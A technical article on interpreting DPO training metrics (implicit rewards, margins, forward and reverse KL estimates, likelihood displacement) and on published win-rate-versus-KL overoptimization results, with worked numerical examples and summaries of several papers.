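
With β = 0.1, a pair with a chosen reward of −1.2 and a rejected reward of −4.0 has the same margin and loss as a pair with rewards of +0.5 and −2.3. Dividing the rewards by β gives log-ratios of −12 and −40 nats for the first pair, and +5 and −23 nats for the second. The chosen response is therefore about 160,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference in the first pair, and about 150 times as likely in the second.

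Margins, like losses, are not directly comparable between runs with different β. A margin of 2.8 means a gap of 28 nats at β = 0.1 but 280 nats at β = 0.01.

In a Hugging Face forum thread, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a TRL user asked how to interpret a chosen reward that had risen to 15 and a rejected reward that had fallen to −35. The user didn't give β. Dividing the rewards by β gives log-ratios of +150 and −350 nats if β = 0.1, or +30 and −70 if β = 0.5. The reference's log-probabilities can sometimes rule out a value of β. Since the policy can't give a response a probability above 1, a log-ratio can't exceed the negative of the reference's log-probability. If the reference gives the chosen responses an average log-probability of −80, their mean log-ratio can't be +150, so β can't be 0.1.

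### Checking the units

The raw log-probabilities are harder to interpret because TRL's documentation defines `logps/chosen` ambiguously, as the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens in the chosen response. This could mean an average per token or an average of whole-response sums. The size of the value usually shows which one was logged. For responses of about 200 tokens, a value near −1.5 must be a per-token average, and a value near −300 must be an average of sums.

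A more exact test uses an evaluation set that stays the same throughout the run. If the reference is the model from which the run started, as in TRL by default, then

(logps/chosen now − logps/chosen at step 0) · β = rewards/chosen now

For example, if the chosen log-probability has fallen from −310 to −322, the change is −12 nats, and at β = 0.1 the logged reward should be −1.2. A mismatch means the trainer has averaged one quantity over tokens and summed the other, or that β is not what the user thinks. The test doesn't work on training batches because they contain different pairs at each step. Twinkle's *DPOMetric* documents another library's logging code, which includes the reference's log-probabilities as well as the policy's, so subtracting the reference's from the policy's gives the log-ratio without β.

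Several libraries have an option that averages over tokens inside the loss. TRL has a loss type called sigmoid_norm, and Together AI has a switch that normalizes log-ratios by length. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* describes a similar setting, dpo.preference_average_log_probs. If the logged rewards use the same averaging as the loss, dividing them by β gives nats per token, so a log-ratio of −12 over 200 tokens appears as −0.06. Multiplying the batch average by the mean length only approximates the average whole-response log-ratio, because the per-token log-ratio can differ between long and short responses.

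TRL can also update the reference during training by periodically mixing the policy's weights into it. After the first such update, the rewards measure distance from the updated reference, so they can stay small while the policy moves a long way from the original model.

The average loss can be used to check the average margin. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss over a batch can't be lower than the loss at the average margin, and it is often much higher. For example, if half the pairs have a margin of 0 and half have a margin of 5.6, the average margin is 2.8 and the average loss is 0.35, while the loss for a single pair at 2.8 is 0.059. If the run uses the DPO loss with no added terms and the average loss is lower than the loss at the average margin, one of the two figures is in the wrong units.

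The sample log in Thinking Machines' guide fails this check. At step 50, with β = 0.1, it shows a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The difference between the two rewards is 0.0215, ten times the printed margin. The printed loss of 0.6838 is possible with a margin of 0.0215, for which the minimum loss is 0.6825, but not with a margin of 0.0021, for which the minimum is 0.6921. So the rewards seem to be in the usual units, and the code that produced the log apparently multiplied the margin by β a second time. Dividing the printed margin by β would therefore give 0.02 nats instead of 0.21.

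### When the chosen reward estimates the forward KL

The forward KL averages over responses sampled from the reference, whereas the log averages over the dataset's responses. How well the log estimates the forward KL therefore depends on how closely the dataset's responses resemble the reference's own. If the chosen responses come from some distribution μ, then

−(mean chosen log-ratio) = KL(μ‖π_θ) − KL(μ‖π_ref)

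When μ is the reference itself, the last term is zero and the right-hand side is the forward KL.

In their study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues argue that this is approximately the case in the usual DPO pipeline, because developers normally fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses before DPO. In the worked example, the forward KL would then be about 12 nats. If the approximation holds, the chosen reward has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference, because the KL divergence starts at zero and can't be negative. This explains why chosen rewards often fall during DPO, which can look like a failure to learn.

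*From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) compares the rewards when Pythia 2.8B is trained with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation data, with and without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. With fine-tuning, the chosen and rejected rewards both fell while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average reward showed little trend and the chosen rewards stayed above zero. The paper reports a similar contrast for a related method, contrastive preference learning, on a robotic bin-picking dataset, where the rewards rose without prior fine-tuning.

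The identity above explains both results. A chosen reward above zero means that KL(μ‖π_θ) is smaller than KL(μ‖π_ref), so the policy fits the chosen responses better than the reference does. This is easy when the reference has never trained on them. After fine-tuning, the reference already fits them well, and most changes make the fit worse. The DPO experiment covers one model size and one dataset, but the direction of the effect follows from the mathematics.

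The same derivation shows that a falling chosen reward doesn't by itself indicate a problem, and Rafailov and colleagues found that some fall accompanied better win rates. But the derivation doesn't show that every fall is harmless, because the forward KL doesn't depend on which new responses receive the lost probability.

The weak assumption is that fine-tuning makes the reference match μ, the distribution of the chosen responses. A preference dataset usually has one chosen response per prompt, and a model trained on that response still spreads its probability over many others, so KL(μ‖π_ref) stays above zero. A reading of 12 nats could come from a KL(μ‖π_θ) of 32 minus a KL(μ‖π_ref) of 20, and neither of these is the distance between the policy and the reference.

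### When the average of both rewards does

In the standard RLHF pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the fine-tuned model itself generates both responses to each prompt, and people then choose between them. If that model is also the DPO reference, the dataset consists of samples from the reference. The labels determine which response counts as chosen, but they don't change the sum of the two log-ratios. So the average over both responses gives an unbiased estimate, as long as the policy has not trained on those pairs:

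forward KL ≈ −(chosen reward + rejected reward) / (2β)

For rewards of −1.2 and −4.0 at β = 0.1, this gives 5.2/0.2, or 26 nats. For rewards of +0.5 and −2.3, it gives 9 nats, although the margin and the loss are the same. Using only the chosen responses would give too low a figure on such data, because people preferred those responses, and training raises the probability of that kind of response relative to the others.

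The same pair of rewards, −1.2 and −4.0, corresponds to a forward KL of 12 nats if the developers fine-tuned the reference on the chosen responses, and 26 nats if the reference generated both responses. An evaluator has to know where the data came from to choose the right formula.

The second formula also requires that the pairs be an unselected sample, generated at temperature 1 without truncation. Developers sometimes generate several responses per prompt and keep only the best and the worst. Suppose four responses have log-ratios of +5, −20, −22 and −23 nats, and the first is rated best and the last worst. All four average −15, but the two that are kept average −9, so the estimate would be 9 nats instead of 15. Dropping pairs that the raters found too close to call can have a similar effect.

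Preference data often comes from other models, which breaks both assumptions. The quick-start example in Hugging Face's documentation trains Qwen3-0.6B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset older than the model, so Qwen3-0.6B can't have generated the responses. The script also doesn't fine-tune on the chosen responses before DPO, so neither formula applies to the rewards it logs.

Preparing a DPO run in ways recommended for better results also makes one of the two formulas more accurate. Thinking Machines recommends either a light round of supervised fine-tuning first or collecting preferences on the model's own responses, because a sharp mismatch between the model and the data produces strange behaviour. Together AI recommends first fine-tuning on the preferred responses when the data differs a lot from what the base model saw in pretraining.

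As with sampled KL, a clearly negative estimate is a warning sign. In the Thinking Machines sample log, the rewards convert to log-ratios of about +0.54 and +0.32 nats, so the second formula gives a forward KL of −0.43. The example starts from the base model Llama-3.2-1B and trains on responses from Anthropic's models. If the estimate stayed negative over more batches, noise would be an unlikely explanation. The policy would be moving towards those responses, as in the run without fine-tuning in *From r to Q*.

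### Training pairs and held-out pairs

Even when the data fits one of the assumptions, pairs from the training set can give a biased estimate. DPO has raised the chosen log-ratio of each training pair and lowered the rejected one, relative to similar pairs the policy has not seen. The first formula therefore tends to give an underestimate on training pairs. The second can be wrong in either direction, depending on which log-ratio has moved more.

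Supervised fine-tuning causes an error in the opposite direction. If the reference has partly memorised the chosen responses, it gives them higher probabilities than it gives to new responses of the same kind. Later training tends to reduce this advantage, so the chosen log-ratios fall further than they would on new responses. Holding pairs out of both DPO and the fine-tuning that preceded it avoids both biases. Rafailov and colleagues used a held-out evaluation set when they treated the negative of the mean chosen log-ratio as a forward KL.

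In the first epoch, the trainer scores each batch before updating on it, so the policy has not yet trained on the pairs it is scoring unless the dataset contains duplicates. From the second epoch onwards, the policy has already trained on those pairs, which biases the logged values. The same bias arises when an evaluator scores the training set with a finished checkpoint. Even in the first epoch, each logged value comes from a different batch and often averages over several steps, during which the policy was changing. Using a fixed held-out set removes the variation between batches. With 500 pairs and a standard deviation of 30 nats among the pair averages, the standard error is 1.3 nats.

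### Which tokens the change comes from

A logged reward does not show how the change is spread over a response. *From r to Q* shows that β times a single token's log-ratio can be interpreted as a token-level reward, even though the training labels apply to whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues changed the salary and the level of the position in a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The token-level rewards changed at the altered words and stayed similar elsewhere. This is a qualitative demonstration on selected examples, but it shows that a few tokens can account for much of the difference in reward between two responses.

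*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared the token probabilities of trained and reference models more systematically. Probabilities generally fell after DPO, and a small share of tokens changed far more than the rest. That share was larger when the KL constraint was weaker. The end-of-response token lost the most probability, and models with weaker constraints generally wrote longer outputs.

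When a trainer truncates long responses to fit a maximum length, it removes the end token, which may be the largest single contribution to the log-ratio. For example, if the policy has lowered that token's log-probability by 4 nats, a response with a log-ratio of −12 would show −8 after losing only the end token. If many responses are truncated, the policy can therefore appear closer to the reference model than it is.

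### KL along the dataset's responses

A log-ratio uses only the probability of the token that appears in the dataset. Suppose the reference gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the dataset contains the first token, the log-ratio is zero, even though the policy has moved 0.3 of the probability from the second token to the third. The KL between the two distributions, computed over the whole vocabulary, is 0.42 nats.

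*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds up such divergences along a response and calls the result the sequential KL divergence. In the forward direction, it is

Σ_t Σ_v π_ref(v | x, y_<t) · [ log π_ref(v | x, y_<t) − log π_θ(v | x, y_<t) ]

where t runs over the positions in the response and v over the vocabulary. Swapping the two models gives the reverse version. The paper tracks this quantity on the preferred and dispreferred responses of a preference dataset built from IMDB film reviews. It grew at different rates on the two, which the paper suggests may be related to DPO's reverse KL constraint. The method it proposes, TDPO, adds a forward KL term for each token to the training objective, with the aim of controlling the divergence while preserving diversity.

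Measuring the sequential KL requires no generation. Both models process the dataset's responses, as in ordinary DPO training, but the evaluator needs their full next-token distributions. Reference log-probabilities stored before the run are not enough, because they cover only the tokens in the dataset. Some memory-saving code also discards the distributions. For example, NVIDIA's optional loss computation processes a response in chunks and discards each chunk's logits after computing the required log-probabilities, so the KL would have to be computed inside that loop.

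The reverse version uses the same formula as the Rao-Blackwellized estimator from the previous section, but applies it to text that the policy did not generate. The forward version is an unbiased estimate of the forward KL when the responses are sampled from the reference. On responses from another model, both versions measure how much the next-token distributions of the policy and the reference differ, but neither estimates a whole-response KL in either direction.

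The sequential KL doesn't measure how the models differ after the policy departs from the dataset's responses. Suppose the reference begins 90% of its responses with "The" and 10% with "Sure", and DPO reverses these proportions. The two models behave identically after "The", but after "Sure" the rest of the response has a reverse KL of 40 nats. If every response in the dataset begins with "The", the sequential KL in the reverse direction is 1.8 nats, all of it from the first position. The actual reverse KL is 1.8 + 0.9 × 40, or about 38 nats, because the policy usually begins with "Sure".

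The sequential KL on the dataset can also overestimate the reverse KL. DPO may change the next-token distributions a great deal in the middle of rejected responses, which the trained policy then rarely generates. Those changes raise the sequential KL but add little to the reverse KL. An evaluator who wants to save compute by using the sequential KL in place of sampled KL should compute both on a few checkpoints of the same run, including a late one, since the policy's own responses tend to differ more from the dataset's as training continues.

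## When the training log looks healthy but the model has moved far

The DPO loss and the metrics logged with it are computed only on the dataset's responses, so a policy can move far from its reference while the loss falls and the margin grows.

### Two cases small enough to check by hand

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Raters disagreed about the first two, so the dataset contains one pair with y1 chosen over y2 and another with y2 chosen over y1.

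| Response | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −2.2 |
| y2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −2.2 |
| y3 (not in the dataset) | 0.10 | 0.90 | +2.2 |

The log-ratios of y1 and y2 have fallen by the same amount, so the margin is still zero on both pairs and the loss is still 0.69. But y1 and y2 now have a combined probability of 0.1, which leaves 0.9 on y3. The KL is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. The chosen log-ratio, now −2.2, shows the change.

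Now suppose there are four possible responses, and the dataset has one pair, which prefers y1 to y2.

| Response | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| y2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| y3 (not in the dataset) | 0.79 | 0.01 | −4.4 |
| y4 (not in the dataset) | 0.01 | 0.79 | +4.4 |

The KL is 3.4 nats, and no quantity in the log has changed. If the policy also raised y1 to 0.15 and lowered y2 to 0.05, the log would look ideal, with a positive chosen reward, a negative rejected reward and a growing margin, but the KL would still be 3.4 nats. The KL also has no upper limit. If the reference had given y4 a probability of 0.0001 and y3 the rest, the same swap would produce a KL of 7.2 nats, and a smaller reference probability for y4 would produce a larger KL.

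The DPO loss on these pairs would not cause either move. In the three-response case, the gradients of the two contradictory pairs cancel when the margin is zero, and in the four-response case, the loss does not depend on how y3 and y4 split their combined probability. But a language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so updates on other prompts also change these probabilities, and the loss on these pairs does not counteract the change.

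### Why the chosen log-ratio is a weaker warning in a real model

In the three-response case, the two dataset responses initially had 90% of the probability, so a fall in their log-ratios forced the KL up. Real responses are far too improbable for a fall in their log-ratios to have this effect. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a training log for GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

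| Epoch | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

A thousand epochs is far more than a normal run, but the run shows a familiar pattern in which the margin improves while both responses become less likely. A log-probability of −247 corresponds to a probability of about 10^−107, so reducing the chosen response's probability to zero would leave the KL practically unchanged. The fall of 61 nats matters only as a sign that the policy may have changed elsewhere, because the parameters that made this response less likely also determine the probabilities of the responses the policy generates. The KL could be small or large, and measuring it requires samples from the policy.

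Knowing the forward KL exactly would not be enough to tell how far the model has moved, because it can be small when the reverse KL is large. For example, a policy might write like the reference half the time and otherwise write text with a log-ratio of 100 nats. On responses sampled from the reference, the log-ratio is about −0.69, so the forward KL is only 0.69 nats, while the reverse KL is about 50 nats. With β = 0.1, the logged rewards for chosen and rejected responses sampled from the reference would both be about −0.07.

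### What the proofs assume

Rafailov and colleagues state the problem in general terms in their study of overoptimization. They write each preference pair as a row of a matrix Q, with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for every other possible response. Multiplying Q by the vector of all log-ratios gives the differences that enter the loss. If Q times a change in the log-ratios is zero, the change is in the null space of Q and leaves the loss unchanged.

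Their Proposition 1 has two conditions:

1. Some non-zero change confined to the dataset's responses lies in the null space of Q.
2. Every prompt has at least one possible response that is not in the dataset.

The loss then has infinitely many minima that assign probability to responses outside the dataset. The result applies to DPO and related methods whose loss is a convex function of the same difference. The paper's example is a contradictory dataset like the one above, for which the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both minimise the DPO loss.

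The second condition is nearly always true of language. Rafailov and colleagues call the first one harder to meet and offer contradictory preferences as a way to meet it. By their definitions, however, any pair meets it, whether or not the preferences contradict each other, because lowering the log-probabilities of both responses by the same number of nats does not change the difference between them. Contradictory preferences are useful because they give the DPO loss a minimum at a finite margin. When the preferences are consistent, the loss can keep falling as the margin grows, so it may have no minimum for the proposition to describe.

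Rafailov and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether training finds a bad solution among the infinitely many that exist. They built a tree in which a policy chooses among three options three times in a row, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned a small recurrent neural network on three of these sequences and then trained it on a single preference between two of them, using DPO and two related losses at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

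All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the preference pair, usually to just a few of them. The trends were similar at each β. In one DPO run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, but repeated runs varied widely, which fits the claim that the loss has many solutions. The experiment used only one preference pair to exaggerate the shortage of data, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much probability a full-sized DPO run would move outside its preference pairs.

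Song and colleagues prove a stronger result about the KL itself. In Proposition 4.1, they assume that the reference gives some response a probability of zero. They then consider policies whose implicit rewards match the true rewards on responses sampled from the reference, with a mean squared error of at most ε after an adjustment for the normalising term Z(x). Even so, at least one of these policies has an infinite reverse KL, and therefore a score of minus infinity on the RLHF objective.

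The proof uses three responses, y1, y2 and y3, and the reference model assigns probability only to y1 and y2. Under the optimal policy, the probabilities of y1 and y2 add up to 1. If the implicit reward of each is too low by √ε, each probability shrinks by a factor of exp(−√ε/β), and y3 receives the remainder. With β = 0.1 and a reward error of 0.01, the factor is 0.905, so the policy assigns 9.5% of its probability to a response that the reference model never produces.

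This existence proof does not show that DPO training would arrive at such a policy. A language model also gives every sequence a nonzero probability, which keeps the KL finite, but the KL can still be large. If the reference gave y3 a probability of e^−100, the policy's 9.5% would contribute about 9 nats.

Song and colleagues prove that RLHF's reverse KL is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute value the learned reward can take. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, the limit is 20 nats at β = 0.1. Song and colleagues also prove a guarantee for DPO, but its error bound is proportional to C√ε, where C is the largest factor by which any policy's probability for a response can exceed the reference's. If the reference gives a response a probability of 10^−107, C is at least 10^107, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

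### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for runs in which the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses both fall. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiments, they gave the model a statement and asked for a one-token answer on whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The probabilities below, measured before DPO and after the largest drop, are averages over ten runs with different prompts.

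| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

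When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the drop in the probability of "Yes" corresponded to a chosen log-ratio of about −3.5 nats. The lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes", so the answer stayed the same. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the chosen log-ratio was similar, at about −4.4 nats, but "Yes" gained probability and the model began to give the opposite answer.

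The previous section explained falling chosen rewards by prior fine-tuning on the chosen responses. That cannot be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues found similar displacement in base models without this fine-tuning. They explain it by how a model scores tokens. Each token has a fixed-length vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding, which the network computes from the text so far. A DPO update on one-token answers pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

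Suppose "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). The update direction is then (−1, −1), and a small step in that direction changes the logits in proportion to −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". The logit for "No" rises relative to the logit for "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit for "Yes" rises relative to both.

### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

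CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where the first term is an inner product and the second a squared length. A higher score means that the responses are more alike to the model, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen log-probability. Computing the scores takes one pass over the dataset, with no training.

To test the prediction, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking (the lowest, the highest and the three quartiles), and trained on each subset separately. In every model they tested, the higher a subset's scores, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring subset it rose. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the inner product of the final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

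The most serious consequence appeared when they used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two answers to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and labelled refusals as preferable. The model already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model's scores decided which was preferred. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. With the same procedure, Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' rates dropped similarly on held-out prompts. DPO had trained the models to prefer one refusal over another, and probability moved from refusals to compliance.

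Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but the refusal rate fell again with larger shares. Adding a supervised loss term that rewards the model for making chosen responses likely also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following. Their filter discards most of the data, and they leave open whether it helps outside safety training. Even where filtering does not help, an evaluator who sees chosen log-probabilities falling can use the score as a diagnostic by reading the highest-scoring pairs first.

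### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Chosen log-probabilities often fall during DPO training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this joint decline absolute drift and distinguishes it from squeezing, in which probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely under the model.

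Researchers still disagree about the cause of displacement. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to the shape of the logarithm. Lowering a rejected response's probability from 0.10 to 0.01 widens the margin by 2.3 nats, while raising a chosen response's probability from 0.10 to 0.19 widens it by only 0.64, so the rejected response can dominate training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one update on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of others with a similar meaning, and suggests that this spillover may cause displacement. In the one-prompt experiments with "No" and "Never", however, the chosen response's probability fell. The difference is compatible with the CHES account, which predicts little displacement when the two responses in a pair are clearly distinct.

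*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes unusually informative reward traces for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers trained InternVL3 models on about 320,000 proprietary preference pairs at β = 0.1. Their method, Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization, weakens the push against the rejected response once the margin passes a target that grows with response length.

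| Method | Chosen reward at the end | Rejected reward at the end | Margin | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about +2 | about −25 | about 27 | +20 nats | −250 nats |
| ACPO | about +10 | about −20 | about 30 | +100 nats | −200 nats |

The margins differ by about a tenth, while the chosen log-ratios differ by 80 nats. A third method, DPO-Shift, also finished with a margin near 27, but its chosen reward gained only about half as much as ACPO's. Judged by margin alone, these runs would have looked nearly identical.

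Under DPO, the chosen reward rose at first, then fell markedly after step 1,000. Huang and colleagues call this fall likelihood displacement. But the reward was still +2, which means the chosen responses remained more likely than under the reference model. *Unintentional Unalignment* defines displacement by comparing the end of training with the start, and by that definition none had occurred.

On POPE, a test of whether models claim to see objects that are not in an image, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.48 before preference training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. DPO improved other scores, including one for following instructions. The POPE results are consistent with the decline having done some damage, but they do not show that ACPO stayed closer to the reference. Some of the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, and a log-ratio of +100 nats on another model's text may mean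 that the policy moved far towards that model's style.

### When falling likelihoods are an improvement

If neither response in a pair is very good, the ideal policy should make both less likely and write something better. Song and colleagues argue that DPO can achieve this when the model has learned features that dataset responses share with unseen ones. In their example, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and only the first two are in the data. The example as printed weights the features by 10 and 1, which makes the unseen response the worst of the three. Swapping the weights makes it the best, as intended.

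The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparing the first two responses is enough to show that the second feature is better, so the third response should be better still. If the reference gives each response a probability of one third and β is 1, the optimal policy gives the third a probability of 0.989. The log-ratio is −3.4 nats for the second response, which was chosen, and −7.9 for the first, which was rejected. The KL is 1.0. The training log would resemble the one from the OLMo-1B run that ended in "Yes", even though this policy almost always gives the best response.

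Song and colleagues tested the idea on 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 features, with 10,000 preference pairs drawn from only 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. When the researchers removed the shared features, so that learning about one response gave no information about another, DPO still raised the average probability of unseen responses but could favour poor ones over the best.

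Real language models have shared features, but the refusal experiment showed that these do not always generalise in the direction raters intended. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that some movement towards unseen responses may be necessary to reach the optimal policy, but too much can be harmful.

### Combining the signals

The responses sampled to measure KL, and so how far the policy has moved, also show how its behavior has changed. An evaluator can read the responses with the highest log-ratios, which contribute most to the KL estimate, and a random selection to see what is typical. Comparing these responses with the reference model's answers to the same prompts makes changes in length, style or refusals easier to spot.

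In the table below, "large" and "small" are relative to other checkpoints from the same or similar runs, because no fixed number of nats separates a safe distance from a harmful one. The chosen log-ratio should come from held-out pairs.

| Margin | Chosen log-ratio | Sampled KL | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | Near zero | Small | Ordinary learning with little drift | Measure the win rate |
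| Growing | Well above zero | Large | Movement towards chosen responses that another model or person wrote | Compare samples with the chosen responses |
| Growing | Well below zero | Large | Likelihood displacement, harmful or beneficial | Read samples, measure the win rate, then inspect the pairs with the highest CHES scores |
| Growing | Well below zero | Small | Change concentrated on text that the policy rarely writes, or a sampling mistake | Check temperature and truncation, then score samples from the reference |
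| Growing | Near zero | Large | Drift towards responses outside the dataset, or a scoring mistake | Repeat the step-0 test, then read the samples with the highest log-ratios |
| Near zero | Well below zero | Large | Contradictory or nearly identical pairs, with both responses falling together | Look for conflicting labels and read samples |
| Near zero | Near zero | Large | Drift that the pairs do not register, or a scoring mistake | Repeat the step-0 test, then read samples |
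| Near zero | Near zero | Small | Little learning so far | Check the learning rate, β and the number of steps |

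## What published curves of win rate against KL show

Researchers plot a measure of quality against KL for many checkpoints to find where quality stops rising. They first did this for reward models, shortly before DPO appeared.

### The origin of the plot

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how much a developer can optimise against an imperfect reward model before the answers get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold score as the measure of true quality.

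They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the best. A formula gives the KL of best-of-n directly, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

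reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β has nothing to do with DPO's.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. That makes it a real prediction and not just a fit.

The horizontal axis is √KL because KL behaves like a squared distance. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps, so √KL increased fairly evenly during training. There is also a theoretical reason, with a short proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Suppose the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a policy with a KL of K can raise the average reward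 by at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t to minimize this limit gives σ√(2K). Raising KL from 2 to 8 nats therefore only doubles the largest possible gain, from 2σ to 4σ.

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much like ending the run early. KL would be very informative if this result held generally, but they warn that it may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

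### DPO's first curve

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues plotted average reward, not win rate, against KL. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also supplied the true reward. The plot combines 22 runs of several methods, with DPO at β = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. They measured reward and whole-response KL every 100 training steps until convergence.

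DPO earned the highest reward at every KL, higher even than PPO runs that could use the classifier's scores. The same classifier defined both the training labels and success, so this result is weaker evidence that DPO uses divergence efficiently on tasks where the labels and the final judge can disagree.

For summarisation and dialogue, where GPT-4 was the judge, the DPO paper plots win rate against sampling temperature and, for dialogue, against training time, but not against KL. In dialogue, DPO quickly came close to its best performance, and its advantage over the dataset's answers then stayed fairly stable. These results gave readers little reason to expect win rate to decline.

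### The 2024 curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC

The overoptimization study by Rafailov and colleagues put win rate on the vertical axis and found the decline. It compares DPO with two other methods, IPO and SLiC, that train on the same implicit reward margin but use different losses. For a margin u, the losses are

- DPO: −log σ(u)
- IPO: (u − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − u)

DPO's loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. SLiC's loss is flat once the margin reaches 1, while IPO's loss rises beyond that point, which pulls the margin back toward 1.

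The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR and then trained them for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs. They tested 63 configurations, covering three losses, three model sizes and seven values of β. They evaluated each model at four evenly spaced checkpoints during the epoch and again at the end, sampling summaries for 256 held-out prompts at temperature 1. GPT-4 Turbo judged the policy's summaries against the dataset's, and the researchers randomised the order of each pair to offset its position bias.

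For all three losses, win rate rose with KL up to a point, then fell for policies that had moved further. The same pattern appeared within single runs. The 6.9-billion-parameter models with loose KL constraints had their highest win rates after about 25% of the epoch, then their win rates fell while their KL kept growing.

The best checkpoint came very early, about 180 steps into an epoch of about 720 at a batch size of 128. The learning rate had finished its 150-step warmup only about 30 steps before. The true peak could be much earlier or later, though, because there were so few checkpoints per epoch. The paper is also inconsistent about which runs peak early. In the main text, they are the runs with wide KL budgets, but according to an appendix caption for the two smaller model sizes, the decline is clearest under a low budget.

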